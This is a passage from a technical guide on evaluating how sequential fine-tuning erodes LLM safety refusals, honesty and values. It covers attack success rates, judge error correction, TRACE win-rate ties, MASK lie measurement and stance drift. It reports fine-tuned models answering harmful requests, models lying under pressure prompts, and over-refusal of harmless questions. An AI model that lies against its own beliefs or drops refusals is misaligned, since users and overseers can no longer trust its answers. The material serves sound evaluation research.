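Neither judge measures how bad a harmful answer is. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this for hate speech with Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. They asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. The SORRY-Bench judge labelled both answers as compliance, although one was a bland sentence about the economy, with a toxicity of 0.040, and the other was a list of insults, at 0.899. Fine-tuning made one model, Mistral-7B, give more toxic compliant answers on average. The other, Llama-3.2-1B, complied more often, but its answers were about as toxic as before.

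Differences between graded scores can also mislead. A step from 1 to 2 on a ten-point harm scale may matter less than a step from 8 to 9. If an evaluator averages only over the answers that complied, each checkpoint's average covers a different set of requests. A model that starts complying with many mild requests could then lower its average harmfulness without becoming safer. Averaging over all requests, with refusals scored as zero, avoids this.

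A win rate already compares two models, so there are no separate before and after scores to subtract. Win rates between successive checkpoints also can't be added up to get the total change. If each checkpoint is only slightly worse than the one before, a judge may call every neighbouring pair a tie even though the last model is much worse than the first. When Wang and colleagues compared instruction following before and after full fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers in 12% of cases and the original's in 58%. The 46-point gap shows how much more often GPT-4 preferred the original, but it doesn't measure the difference in quality.

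### Ten points at the bottom and in the middle

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 requests, so a ten-point rise in ASR always means 24 more harmful answers. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the number of harmful answers, but a rise from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth.

The low end matters even more if users can try again. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

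$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With ten attempts, a rise in $p$ from 5% to 15% doubles this probability, from 40% to 80%. A rise from 50% to 60% makes almost no difference, because both values are above 99.9%. Real requests vary in how often they succeed, so these figures are only illustrative. ASR also cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already complies with 95% of harmful requests can get only 5 points worse. Changes in ASR are therefore hard to compare between models with very different starting rates.

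The same formula explains why many published ASRs aren't comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study that reported success rates of 0.89 for one attack method and 0.31 for another. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request for the first method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but had generated only one answer for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison is valid only if the ASRs estimate comparable quantities and estimate them accurately. Within one training sequence, an evaluator can keep the quantities comparable by using the same requests, number of answers and sampling settings at every checkpoint. Accuracy is harder to achieve because it depends on the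 judge.

### Giving refusal a sign

Refusing is the right response to a request for a bomb recipe and the wrong one to a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A refusal rate over a mixture of such prompts has no good direction. If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts in the test, and $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes in refusal rate on harmful and harmless prompts, the raw rate changes by

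$$\Delta_{\text{raw}}=h\,\Delta_H+(1-h)\,\Delta_B$$

A model improves by refusing more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, so two improvements can cancel out in a raw refusal rate computed over both. With equal numbers of each, a model that refuses 20 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 20 points fewer of the harmless ones has the same raw rate as before. A model that starts refusing everything has a much higher one. Positive backward transfer on the raw rate can therefore be good or bad, and telling which requires scoring harmful and harmless prompts separately.

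In the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's ASR from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% and lowered its over-refusal rate on a set of difficult harmless questions from 72.4% to 12.3%. If we count as a refusal every answer to a harmful request that the judge didn't label harmful, and weight the two sets equally, the raw refusal rate fell from 83.3% to 39.4%, a backward transfer of −43.9 points. This figure overstates the forgetting, because more than two thirds of the drop came from harmless questions that the model used to refuse wrongly.

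The remedy is to sort the prompts, before any training, by the response the developer wants, and to score each group by the share of wanted responses:

$$g_{\text{harmful}}=1-\mathrm{ASR},\qquad g_{\text{harmless}}=1-\text{over-refusal rate}$$

Higher is now better in both columns, and the evaluator always subtracts the earlier score from the later one. The forgetting measure also works as written, because the maximum in its formula is again the best checkpoint's score. Llama-3-8B's changes become −27.7 points on harmful requests and +60.1 on harmless ones.

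Sorting the prompts is error-prone. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o label test prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful, and agreed with 78% of the 100 labels they checked by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The set also had ten prompts on political activities. They judged that answering one of these would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. If such prompts are counted as harmful, a model that learns to answer them sensibly appears to lose alignment. Borderline prompts are better put in a third category that counts as neither gain nor loss.

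The measured change can also depend on which undisputedly harmful prompts are used. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the model was much less harmful than M0 on SORRY-Bench but more harmful than M0 on prompts from BeaverTails. A claim that fine-tuning made a model safer or less safe should therefore name the test set.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

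Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it labels safe. If $\pi$ is the true ASR, the observed rate will on average be

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

The first term is the harmful answers the judge catches, and the second is the harmless answers it wrongly flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the classical relationship for misclassified data.

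Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model's true ASR rises from 10% at M0 to 30% after fine-tuning. The observed rates are

$$0.90\times0.10+0.05\times0.90=0.135$$

$$0.90\times0.30+0.05\times0.70=0.305$$

A true change of 20 points shows up as 17. The same shrinkage applies anywhere on the scale, because subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

$$\text{observed change}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\text{true change}$$

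Here the factor in brackets is 0.85. If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates at both checkpoints, the observed change has the right sign but is somewhat too small. Ratios are less reliable. In this example the true rate tripled, but the observed rate rose only by a factor of 2.3, because false alarms inflated the low starting rate.

Solving the first formula for $\pi$ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology:

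$$\hat\pi=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

For the later checkpoint, the formula gives 0.255 divided by 0.85, which is the true 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to judge models and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct labels are known.

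The correction works poorly with a weak judge. If sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity 0.70, the denominator is 0.30, so any error in the observed rate more than triples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that using one calibration set for two models can bias the comparison if the judge's error rates differ between them. This bias can be severe when the denominator is small. An evaluator of sequential fine-tuning should therefore have people label some answers from both M0 and the final checkpoint, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

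### When fine-tuning changes the judge's errors

Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so the judge may well make different errors on its answers afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true ASR is 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so the expected observed ASR is 46%. For the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the expected observed ASR is 60%. If the two systems were M0 and M3, the model would seem to have become 14 points less safe even though its true ASR had not changed, and the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

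Style alone can have an effect of this size. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 50 harmful and 50 safe answers and had a language model rewrite them in other styles without changing their meaning. Human annotators relabelled the rewritten versions and agreed with at least 99% of the original labels. Four widely used judge models were less consistent. The table compares the original answers with versions rewritten as stories. Its last column applies the formula above to each judge's error rates, assuming a true ASR of 50%.

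| Judge | Harmful answers missed | False alarms on safe answers | Observed ASR when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

If a model learned only a narrative style from fine-tuning, the HarmBench classifier would rate it 16 points safer and Llama Guard would rate it 4 points less safe. One answer changes a figure in the error columns by 2 points, so the smaller differences may be noise. Rewriting the answers as bullet points had much less effect, so the risk depends on which style the model learns from the fine-tuning data.

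Tasks with one-letter answers provide a more extreme case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found that some then answered safety questions with a single character too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although answering "C" to a request for help with a crime is useless rather than harmful. In the checkpoints with the best task accuracy, the harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rates were 8.5% and 7.0% respectively.

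Even if evaluators label such replies correctly, a model that answers everything with "C" has an ASR and an over-refusal rate of zero, the best possible score on both. Evaluators therefore need to count a third outcome, answers that neither refuse nor address the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting the answers' perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. High values suggest incoherence.

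### Could judge error explain the rise in the running example?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the HarmBench classifier, which missed three times as many harmful answers in story form, and no human checked its labels. Their results should not be corrected with the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured. With false alarms on 22% of safe answers, even a perfectly safe model would have an observed ASR of 22%, yet Llama-3-8B scored 5.8% before fine-tuning. Plain refusals are presumably easier to label than the safe answers in that test. If so, the false alarm rate could rise when fine-tuning replaces plain refusals with vaguer but still harmless answers.

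If Llama-3-8B's true attack success rate had stayed at about 5%, the classifier's false-alarm rate on safe answers would have had to rise from at most 6% before fine-tuning to roughly 30% afterwards to explain the whole measured increase. Results from a second judge, WildGuard, also suggest a real loss. On 60 other harmful prompts, the refusal rate it measured fell from 97% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and from 72% to 15% for Mistral, averaged over three task orders. Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm, and the same change of style could have affected both judges' scores. Still, judge error seems much more likely to have distorted the size of the increase than to have created it.

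### TRACE and its ties

Wang and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion with the TRACE benchmark, that safety was "largely unaffected by continual learning on general tasks". They estimated the benchmark's Safety Delta with a pairwise win rate. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat 178 prompts asking for hate speech, before and after training on the eight tasks. GPT-4 compared the old and new answers and either chose the less harmful one or rated them as having "an equal level of harm". It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped to reduce bias towards the first or second answer, and most pairs were ties.

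Using three of the same tasks, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found average ASR increases of 16.6 points in Mistral and 27.7 in Llama-3-8B. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most comparisons can be ties even when the loss of refusals is severe. Suppose the original model refuses all 178 prompts and the fine-tuned model complies with 27.7% of them, or 49. An accurate judge would prefer the original's answer in those 49 cases and declare a tie in the other 129, so 72% of the comparisons would be ties. The relevant figure is the fine-tuned model's share of losses minus its share of wins.

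Ties can hide a loss in other ways. If GPT-4 gives different verdicts when the order of the replies is swapped, an evaluator who counts this as a tie misses small differences. A refusal and a garbled reply also tie, because they are equally harmless. At least one of the TRACE models had trouble producing sensible answers. Llama-2-13B-Chat, trained with LoRA, scored 0.579 on classifying central bank statements before training on the last task, German text simplification, and zero afterward. Guessing among the three options would have scored about a third, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. A model in that state may fail to write hate speech on request whether or not it still tends to refuse.

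The metric isn't the only difference between the studies, however:

- **Models.** Llama-2-Chat may simply hold on to its refusals better than Mistral or Llama-3. It isn't immune, since Fraser and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which the 7-billion-parameter version became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.
- **Training.** Wang and colleagues used large batches, so full fine-tuning on all eight tasks took only about 1,100 updates, and their LoRA runs took about 1,600. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made 2,808 updates on three tasks, with a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each update) twice that of TRACE's LoRA runs. More and larger updates could well do more damage.
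- **Prompts.** TRACE tested only hate speech, while the HarmBench requests also cover cybercrime and weapons. Fine-tuning may weaken some kinds of refusal more than others.

Task order is a less likely explanation. TRACE ended with German text, but ASR also rose by 10 to 28 points in the four runs where Ruellan and Benavides-Prado put German last.

These differences could account for much of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that TRACE's metric missed a loss of the same size. But a majority of ties was too weak a basis for concluding that safety was largely unaffected. The metric itself could be tested with little extra work, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released their models' answers along with the judge's labels. Anyone could run TRACE's pairwise prompt on answers from before and after fine-tuning and see whether the losses clearly outnumber the wins.

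## Scoring honesty and adherence to values

A judge can usually tell from an answer alone whether a model refused a harmful request. Honesty is harder to score, because a false answer may be a mistake or a lie, and the two can be worded identically.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

An answer is truthful if it's correct, and honest if it matches what the model holds true, even when the model is wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

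Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) object in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of questions that many people answer with a misconception, scores only whether the answer is true. Suppose M0 takes a test of 100 such questions, and the evaluator somehow also knows what the model believes about each one. Models A, B and C are three possible results of fine-tuning M0.

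| Model | Correct beliefs | Correct answers | Answers that match the belief | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 60% | 0 |
| A | 45 | 45 | 100 | 45% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 85 | 60% | +15 points |
| C | 45 | 45 | 100 | 60% | +15 points |

Backward transfer on TruthfulQA is −15 points for all three models. Model A has forgotten 15 facts, but its answers still match its beliefs, and its confidence has fallen in step with its accuracy. Model B has forgotten nothing, but 15 of its answers contradict its beliefs. Model C has forgotten the same 15 facts as A and is now overconfident. Only B has become less honest, so interpreting the drop as a loss of honesty would be wrong for A and C.

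### Eliciting the belief and the statement separately

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. As a working definition, Ren and colleagues count a model's answer as its belief if nothing in the prompt encourages a lie and the model answers related questions consistently. Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples. Each contains a proposition with a missing value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, the correct value, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.

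The evaluator gives the model the pressure prompt and records its statement, then asks about the same proposition neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition calls for a yes-or-no answer. A judge model converts every reply into a value for the gap, and a program compares the values. If the neutral replies disagree with one another, the model is scored as showing no belief on that example. A reply under pressure that commits to no value counts as evasion, and a definite statement that differs from a consistent belief counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

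Two other studies restrict the test to facts that the model knows. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as a position that the model takes in all five sampled answers when acting as an ordinary helpful assistant, and excludes questions on which that position is false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of lying as the probability of a false answer when the model has a motive to lie, again on questions it can answer correctly. Under either definition, ignorance alone can't explain a false answer. Across a sequence of checkpoints, this holds only if the evaluator checks at each one which facts the model still knows.

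### Backward transfer on a lying score

An evaluator can add MASK to the score matrix as a fixed column and subtract M0's score. Its main honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies. Evasions and missing beliefs count as not lying, so a model with few consistent beliefs has few chances to lie. Llama-3.2-1B lied on 13.1% of the examples, compared with 23.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. But the 1B model was explicitly honest on only 13.9%, and was evasive or had no belief on the remaining 73%.

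Fine-tuning that destroys knowledge could therefore raise the honesty score. Suppose M0 has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 propositions and lies about 240 of them, and the fine-tuned model has beliefs on 500 and lies about 200. The main score rises from 0.76 to 0.80. If we divide by the number of beliefs instead, honesty falls:

$$1-\frac{240}{800}=0.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{200}{500}=0.60$$

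Ren and colleagues also computed this normalized version, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both scores. The normalized score still has a weakness for measuring change, because the 500 propositions may be easier or harder to lie about than the original 800. A cleaner comparison uses only the set $B$ of examples on which the model has a consistent belief at both checkpoints:

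$$\Delta_k^{\text{honesty}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(L_{0,i}-L_{k,i}\big)$$

Here $L_{k,i}$ is 1 if checkpoint $k$ lies on example $i$ and 0 otherwise, so a negative value means more lying than at M0. The evaluator has to measure the model's beliefs separately at each checkpoint. If fine-tuning has changed what the model believes, comparing its new statements with M0's beliefs would label honest answers as lies. The evaluator should also report the size of $B$, which shrinks as beliefs disappear or become inconsistent.

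The measured lying rate depends on the number of attempts, as attack success rate does. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 23.5% of examples in a single run, and at least once in ten runs on 46.7% of examples. A fine-tuned model may also lie less because it has become worse at playing the role in the pressure prompt. An apparent gain in honesty therefore needs a check that the model still follows ordinary instructions.

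### Admitting ignorance

MASK tests whether a model is honest about facts it knows. Honesty also includes saying "I don't know", and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken that habit, because question-and-answer datasets usually supply an answer to every question. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and found that it admitted ignorance much less reliably afterwards. About 60 training updates on examples of admitting ignorance restored most of the habit.

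Shi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the original model's internal activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The same classifiers still worked on the fine-tuned model, so they conclude that the model had kept its awareness of what it doesn't know and had only stopped expressing it. The quick recovery supports this. The classifier result is somewhat weaker evidence, because the classifiers may detect something odd about the questions rather than the model's awareness.

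Their two scores behave very differently when a model overdoes its caution. The first is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines (recall) with the share of its refusals that are right (precision):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The second measure is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the refusal rate on answerable ones. A model that declines every question scores zero on this measure, but its F1 is 0.667 if half the questions are unanswerable (precision 0.5, recall 1).

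Shi and colleagues tested a method that mixes "I don't know" examples into the fine-tuning data. On three of their five tests, its F1 scores were 67.1, 67.0 and 66.9%, and its refusal differences were only 2.3, 1.4 and 6.8 points. A model that declines nearly every question would score almost exactly the same. Ordinary fine-tuning had a lower F1 on all three tests but refusal differences of 14 to 23 points, so it distinguished the two kinds of question better. Backward transfer on F1 could therefore show a gain when the model has only stopped answering. The refusal difference avoids this problem, and reporting its two parts separately is even better.

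### Restraint and confidence as separate columns

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, scored 14 models on 3,000 questions chosen to lie beyond a model's knowledge. Some concern invented people or things, some concern events after the model's training data ends, and others concern very obscure facts or details missing from a supplied document. A model can abstain, hedge, or give an unqualified answer, which is right or wrong. The first two scores are

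$$\text{restraint}=\frac{n_{\text{abstain}}+n_{\text{hedge}}}{N},\qquad \text{avoidance of false assertion}=1-\frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{N}$$

Avoidance of false assertion exceeds restraint by exactly the share of unqualified correct answers. If the model learns 150 of the obscure facts from a customer's data and now states them plainly where it used to abstain, restraint falls by 5 points because the model knows more, while avoidance of false assertion stays the same. Fine-tuning on recent news could similarly make some of the later events answerable, so the evaluator has to review at each checkpoint which questions still belong in the test.

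The third score measures calibration. In a separate turn, Şenol and colleagues asked each model for its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared this with its accuracy on unqualified answers only. Across the 14 models, calibration didn't reliably rise or fall with restraint, though a sample this small leaves much uncertainty. A model can stay calibrated while losing restraint, or the reverse, so the two scores need separate columns.

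Calibration is also hard to compare across checkpoints, because they can differ in which questions they answer and which they decline. A model that starts answering harder questions may look worse calibrated even if nothing has changed on the questions it answered before. An evaluation can remove this effect by comparing calibration only on questions that both checkpoints answered, and can report the number of new answers separately.

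### Refusal and truthfulness change by different amounts

Bach and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) and TruthfulQA on the same models. Besides their main method, which picks training examples from the middle of the range, they tried picking the ones that would change the parameters least. These are the scores, in percent and averaged over checkpoints:

| Model | ASR, smallest change | ASR, middle of the range | TruthfulQA, smallest change | TruthfulQA, middle of the range |
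|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 10.2 | 50.2 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 18.3 | 45.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 48.6 | 42.8 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the two selections differ by 1.8 points in ASR and 7.7 points in TruthfulQA. With the main method, the standard deviation on this model was 7.1 points for ASR and 1.3 for TruthfulQA, so measuring only refusals would have shown no clear difference between the selections.

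Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the attack success rate to 17.4%, from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The TruthfulQA score was nearly the same, at 38.1% compared with 38.2%, so a method that protects refusal may do nothing for truthfulness.

The TruthfulQA figures don't show whether honesty changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, Bach and colleagues' main method scored 4.3 points higher on TruthfulQA than ordinary fine-tuning, while scores on four tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense differed by at most 1.6 points, so a general loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. The models could still have differed in how readily they repeat popular misconceptions, in what they hold true, or in both. Separating these would take a procedure like MASK's.

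### Preference pairs and written policies

Unlike honesty, adherence to values often can't be checked against facts. Researchers mainly score it using preference pairs, a judge that applies a written policy, or a profile of the stances a model takes.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which people have marked as better. The simplest score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability. Guessing would score about half. Because higher is better and every pair has a known label, the backward transfer formula applies without changes. It is harder to know what the labels measure. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take similar stances and differ mainly in length, tone and writing style. A model's score on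 such pairs could therefore stay the same when its values change, or fall because its style changed.

A judge model grades how well each answer conforms to a written policy that states what the developer wants. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a project to evaluate models for government use in Dutch, defines each value and describes the expected behaviour. For honesty, the judge decides whether the model openly acknowledged its limitations or confidently made up an answer.

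The scores then depend on the wording of the grading instructions. Li and colleagues published theirs for *LifeAlign*, which use a scale from 1 to 10. For a harmful prompt, a polite refusal that cites safety principles gets a 10 and a generic refusal gets an 8. If fine-tuning on customer mail makes a model's refusals curt, its harmlessness grade can fall by 2 points even if it gives no more harmful answers than before. Harmful help and refusing a safe prompt both get a 1, so an evaluator can't tell from the average which has become more common.

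For truthfulness, a correct answer scores 8 to 10, "I don't know" scores 5, and a confident falsehood scores 2. A model that forgets a fact and admits it may drop from 9 to 5 despite being honest. The score mixes truthfulness with honesty, which may be reasonable for ranking answers but makes a change in the score hard to interpret.

### Profiles of stances

The developer has specified no correct answer to many political and moral questions, but evaluators can still record which positions a model takes. Bhatia and colleagues assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, was neutral on or opposed the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. Averaging the probabilities over a topic gives a profile,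 such as 30% support, 50% neutral and 20% oppose.

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities between two checkpoints:

$$M_s=v_k(s)-v_0(s)$$

Here $v_k(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $k$. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before this probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general instruction data. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share by 0.38, and most of the shift happened in the first 9% of the steps. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supporting share by 0.15. The models picked up the stances in their data, although neither dataset's makers had set out to teach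 political views. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Later training on preference pairs usually changed the profiles less. Bhatia and colleagues call that drift minimal, which doesn't seem to fit all their results. On climate change, UltraFeedback raised the supporting share by 0.20 with the training algorithm PPO and by 0.27 with SIMPO. Both changes were larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration. With preference pairs they built from answers taking opposite stances, DPO moved support for immigration by as much as 0.53.

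Customers who fine-tune a model on examples of desired answers use the same kind of training that set the models' values in these experiments. It is less certain how much that training would change a released model's values, because Bhatia and colleagues began with pretrained models that hadn't yet learned to behave as assistants.

### Distance is change, not loss

Backward transfer can't summarize a profile. The three probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero, and an average over the three columns is zero however far the model has moved. A distance avoids the cancellation. One common choice is half the sum of the absolute changes:

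$$D(v_0,v_k)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_s\big|v_k(s)-v_0(s)\big|$$

If the profile above moves from 30, 50 and 20% to 45, 40 and 15%, the distance is half of 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15, so 15% of the probability has moved from one stance to another.

Averaging answers over a topic before computing the distance can also hide changes. If half of the immigration questions switch from support to opposition and the other half switch the opposite way, the topic's profile stays the same. Computing the distance for each question and then averaging would reveal the change. But with only five answers per question, two samples from the same model will also differ somewhat, so the evaluator needs to measure that difference for comparison.

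A distance has no good or bad direction. A model that becomes 15 points more supportive of immigration and one that becomes 15 points less supportive can be equally far from M0, and nothing in the calculation makes either shift a loss. A loss requires a target profile $v^*$ from the developer's written principles:

$$\text{loss}=D(v_k,v^*)-D(v_0,v^*)$$

If the principles require neutrality on a topic, the example model's distance from the target has grown from 0.50 to 0.60, a loss of 0.10. "Neutral" is still ambiguous because it can include refusals to discuss the question, so a model that refuses more often may seem to have moved closer to the target.

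In other cases, the training is meant to change the model's stance, so penalizing distance from the old profile would penalize success. *Thomson* (2026), a study of adapting large models for national use, has five judge models grade answers on contested geopolitical topics and converts their majority verdicts into a realignment score from 0 to 100. It tracks refusals of unsafe requests separately. The competing methods changed the models' stances but reduced these refusals, while the proposed method, Snowdon, changed stances more and reduced refusals by only 0.8 points.

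### One model, three values of backward transfer

*LifeAlign* shows how much the result can depend on the score used. Li and colleagues computed backward transfer on the judge's grade and on two measures of word overlap with a reference answer, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of one to four words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Their table includes O-LoRA, which trains each task in directions intended not to interfere with earlier ones, and CPPO, an earlier method for learning preferences in sequence.

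| Model and method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B with O-LoRA | −11.16 | −1.93 | −18.28 |
| Mistral-7B with *LifeAlign* | +1.76 | −1.10 | −1.74 |
| Mistral-7B with CPPO | −9.86 | −4.83 | +0.04 |

The model trained with O-LoRA forgot almost nothing as measured by ROUGE-L but a great deal as measured by the judge's grade. On Mistral, the two measures even have opposite signs. Li and colleagues average the three values in their main results, which gives −10.46 for O-LoRA. That average is hard to interpret because word overlap and a judge's grade have no common unit.

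Word overlap is weak evidence about values because a few words can reverse an answer's meaning. Suppose the reference is "You should not mix these two chemicals". The dangerous answer "You should mix these two chemicals" contains six of the reference's seven words in order and has a ROUGE-L score of 0.92 if precision and recall count equally. The safe answer "Combining them is dangerous" shares no words with the reference and scores zero. Fine-tuning can also change length and phrasing, which would lower overlap even if every answer still followed the policy.

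The judge's grade should get more weight than the other two scores because it is closer to what the developer cares about, but it is still affected by the judge's errors and quirks in the grading instructions. If the scores disagree as much as they do for O-LoRA, someone should read a sample of answers from before and after fine-tuning, and only then call the result forgetting.

### When the policy itself has changed

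After a developer revises a policy, only the prompts whose correct answer stays the same can measure retention. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and the old and new policies require the same answer on 80 and opposite answers on the other 20. The developer trains M0 on the revised policy to get M1.

| Prompts | M0 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 unaffected prompts, correct answers | 72 | 70 |
| 20 changed prompts, correct under the old policy | 18 | 5 |
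| 20 changed prompts, correct under the new policy | 2 | 15 |

The model's score falls from 90 to 75 under the old policy, a backward transfer of −15. It rises from 74 to 85 under the new policy at both checkpoints, a gain of 11. An evaluator who updates the judge's instructions between the two tests would compare M0's score of 90 under the old policy with M1's score of 85 under the new one and report a loss of 5. The actual loss is from 90% to 87.5% on the unaffected prompts.

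A high retention score can also mean that training failed to make an intended change in values. When Bhatia and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-3-3B on pairs that preferred opposition to immigration, the share of its responses supporting immigration fell by only 0.02. Measured as distance from the old profile, that is excellent retention, but for a developer who wanted the change, the training had almost no effect.

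A revision can also change behaviour that should stay the same. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained on behaviour that is right in one context can carry it into another where it is wrong. For example, a model retrained to discuss drug doses with hospital staff may start giving the same answers to anonymous teenagers. The unaffected prompts should therefore include some that closely resemble the changed ones, such as the same question from a different user. A test whose unaffected prompts all concern unrelated subjects would probably miss this kind of loss.

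## Choosing the checkpoint to compare with

Most of the changes calculated so far subtract M0's score. Researchers also compare with the pretrained model, the previous checkpoint or the best checkpoint so far, and some compare with a required level, even if no checkpoint has ever reached it. The same test results can show a loss against one of these references and a gain against another.

### One run, five references

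Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on science, German and code, in that order. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 52.1% at M0, then 65.4%, 72.9% and 57.9% after each stage. The safe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, is 100% minus the ASR, which gives 47.9%, 34.6%, 27.1% and 42.1%. The table compares M3's 42.1% with each reference. The best checkpoint so far appears twice because the result depends on which checkpoint the search starts from.

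| Reference | Question it answers | Calculation | Result for M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Is any alignment left? | 42.1 minus the pretrained model's rate | Needs a separate test |
| M0 | What did the whole sequence cost? | 42.1 − 47.9 | 5.8 points lost |
| Previous checkpoint, M2 | What did the last step cost? | 42.1 − 27.1 | 15.0 points gained |
| Best so far, searching from M0 | How far is the model below its peak? | 42.1 − 47.9 | 5.8 points lost |
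| Best so far, searching from M1 | How far is it below its peak since tuning began? | 42.1 − 34.6 | 7.5 points gained |
| Required level, here 80% | Is the model safe enough to use? | 42.1 − 80.0 | 37.9 points short |

The gain of 7.5 points comes from applying the forgetting formula of Chaudhry and colleagues literally, with M0 left out. Both gains in the table are real, but they are improvements on a model that earlier training had already damaged, so they are not evidence that the model kept its alignment. Anyone claiming that a model kept its alignment should compare it with M0 and include M0 in any search for the best earlier score.

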